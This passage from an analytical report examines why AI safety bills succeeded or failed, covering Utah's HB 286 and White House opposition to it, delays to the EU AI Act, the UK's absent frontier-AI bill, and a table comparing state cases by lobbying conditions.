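Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, was structured much like California's SB 53. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put its heaviest duties on developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. It would have required developers to report safety incidents within 15 days and large developers to publish a safety plan. Fiefia added child protection plans for popular chatbots and let whistleblowers sue, Broadband Breakfast reported. A House committee approved the bill without dissent in late January 2026.

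In a one-sentence memo to Utah on 12 February, the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable", according to the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs' *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The only reason it gave was that the bill conflicted with the administration's AI agenda. The bill's Senate sponsor said the White House had national security concerns but did not explain them when asked, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

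The bill died, and Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed the memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it", as quoted in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). The timing makes this less certain, because KUER reported that the bill had been stuck in the House since the beginning of February, more than a week before the memo. White House officials may have spoken to legislators before putting anything in writing, or the bill may already have had other problems. Accounts also disagree about where the bill died. Broadband Breakfast says it was in the Senate.

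Utah's governor, the Republican Spencer Cox, said AI regulation "should be left to the states", but the state's AI bill never reached him. Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026) describes digital billboards against Sacks that supporters put up in Salt Lake City, but these didn't help the bill either. Fifty Republican state legislators complained to Trump about the pressure on Utah and other states. In Florida, an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis passed the Senate that winter, but the House speaker refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view.

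It is hard to say how much industry lobbying contributed to the Utah bill's death. Brad Carson blamed Sacks in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*, saying Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way". Sacks came to the White House from venture capital, so he may have opposed such laws before anyone lobbied him. The industry benefited from the bill's death, and companies may have asked for the memo, but none of the evidence about Utah shows that they did.

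Fiefia won his primary after sponsoring HB 286. He beat Dan McCay, a sitting state senator, by 69.5% to 30.5% on 23 June, the same day Alex Bores lost his primary in New York. Local primaries depend on many things, and no spending figures were found for this one, so the result doesn't show that voters rewarded Fiefia for the bill. But it gives other Republicans a reason to doubt that defying the White House on AI will end their careers.

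### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy had proposed codes of conduct for these developers in place of binding rules. France and Germany each had a start-up they hoped would compete with American companies, and that hope may have mattered as much as lobbying. The final act kept binding rules but applied the strictest only to the most powerful models.

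EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay parts of the AI Act, and Goodwin lists that agreement as one sign of the worry about overregulation that preceded Colorado's new law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that duties for high-risk systems would be postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties resemble Colorado's and affect many ordinary businesses. Legislators in both Europe and the United States seem to have retreated further on broad rules than on rules for a few large developers.

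Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful AI models. It won the election, but no bill to do this had appeared by early December 2026. The government largely controls which bills Parliament debates, so opponents only have to persuade ministers to wait. Without a bill, there is no vote or veto to study, and the delay alone doesn't show whether ministers listened to companies, feared for investment or had other priorities.

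### Comparing the cases

The table scores each case on seven conditions that might help or hurt the industry. The scores are judgements, not measurements. "Dependence" means how much the local economy relies on AI companies and their data centres, and "unity" means how far companies opposed the measure together. Federal pressure counts as high only where the federal government acted against a particular state's bill or law.

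| Case | Type | Result | Dependence | Unity | Salience | Executive's position | Federal pressure | Text to copy | Disclosed spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024–25 | Frontier | Veto, then a weaker law | High | High, then medium | High, then medium | Against, then for | Low, then medium | No, then partly | Google: about $950,000 in one quarter. Meta: at least $4.6 million in 2025, all subjects |
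| New York, 2025–26 | Frontier | Weakened law | Medium | Medium | Medium | For a weaker text | Medium | Yes | One group: at least $300,000 |
| Colorado, 2024–26 | Broader | Law replaced by a weaker one | Low | High | Medium | For a weaker text | High | No | $69.6 million in 2023–24, all industries and subjects |
| Virginia, 2025 | Broader | Veto | High | Unclear | Low | Against | Low | Yes | Not found |
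| Connecticut, 2024–26 | Broader, with one frontier section | Two failures, then a narrower law | Low | High | Medium | Against twice, then for | Low, then medium | Partly | Not found |
| Illinois, 2026 | Frontier | Law with audits | Low | Low | Medium | For | Medium | Yes | Not found |
| Utah, 2026 | Frontier | Bill died | Low | Unclear | Medium | For state regulation | High | Yes | Not found |
| European Union | Both | Law softened and partly delayed | Medium | Unclear | Unclear | Divided governments | Not applicable | No | Not found |
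| United Kingdom | Frontier | No bill | Medium | Unclear | Low | Promised a bill | Not applicable | Yes | Not found |

The governor's position matches the result in every American case except Utah, where the bill never reached the governor. This agrees with Baumgartner and colleagues, who found that an administration's position mattered far more than money. But the match is partly circular, because a veto is both the governor's position and the result. It is stronger evidence where the governor took a position well before the decision, as Polis did when he signed the first Colorado act. Even then, it doesn't explain why governors hold their views.

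A state's dependence on AI companies predicts the success of lobbying less well than one might expect. Illinois relies on these companies much less than California does, and it passed a stricter law. But Colorado and Connecticut also rely on them less, and Colorado retreated while Connecticut held out for two years. Governor Lamont worried that Connecticut might scare away start-ups, even though the state has little AI industry.

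Companies did well when other employers sided with them, as in Colorado, and badly in Illinois, where the leading developers broke with their trade groups. But trade groups and employers were fairly united against SB 5 in Connecticut and still lost. Having an existing law to copy helped in Illinois, but the bills in Virginia and Utah failed despite having one.

Whether federal pressure worked seems to have depended on party. Republican legislative leaders in Florida went along with the White House, and those in Utah may have done so, while Democratic governors in Connecticut and Illinois signed bills despite Trump's executive order. The administration had also pressured lawmakers in other Republican states, some of whom considered the contacts improper, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A lawsuit may work on either party, since Colorado's Democrats dropped the clause that the Justice Department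 had challenged.

These cases can't show whether companies won more often where they spent more. No spending totals were found for four of the seven states, and the $69.6 million figure for Colorado, from Bzdek's (2025) column *The big winner of the special session*, covers every industry in the state.

Better figures would not fully solve the problem, because there are too few cases. If each of the seven conditions is simply present or absent, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. Chance is a danger too. Suppose all seven conditions were coin tosses with no connection to the results in the five states outside California and New York. The chance that at least one would still line up perfectly with all five results, in one direction or the other, is:

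1 − (15/16)⁷ ≈ 36%

The broad bills tended to unite businesses, while the frontier bill in Illinois divided them, so the cases can't show whether a bill's breadth or unity among businesses mattered more.

Connecticut offers the best comparison because much stayed the same between 2025 and 2026, including the governor, the bill's main author and the Senate vote. In 2026, trade groups were still asking for a veto, and growing federal threats against state laws should have made Governor Lamont more cautious. He probably signed because the bill had become narrower and included his own proposals. But public worry about AI had also risen, and the governorship was up for election that year, so even these two decisions have more than one good explanation.
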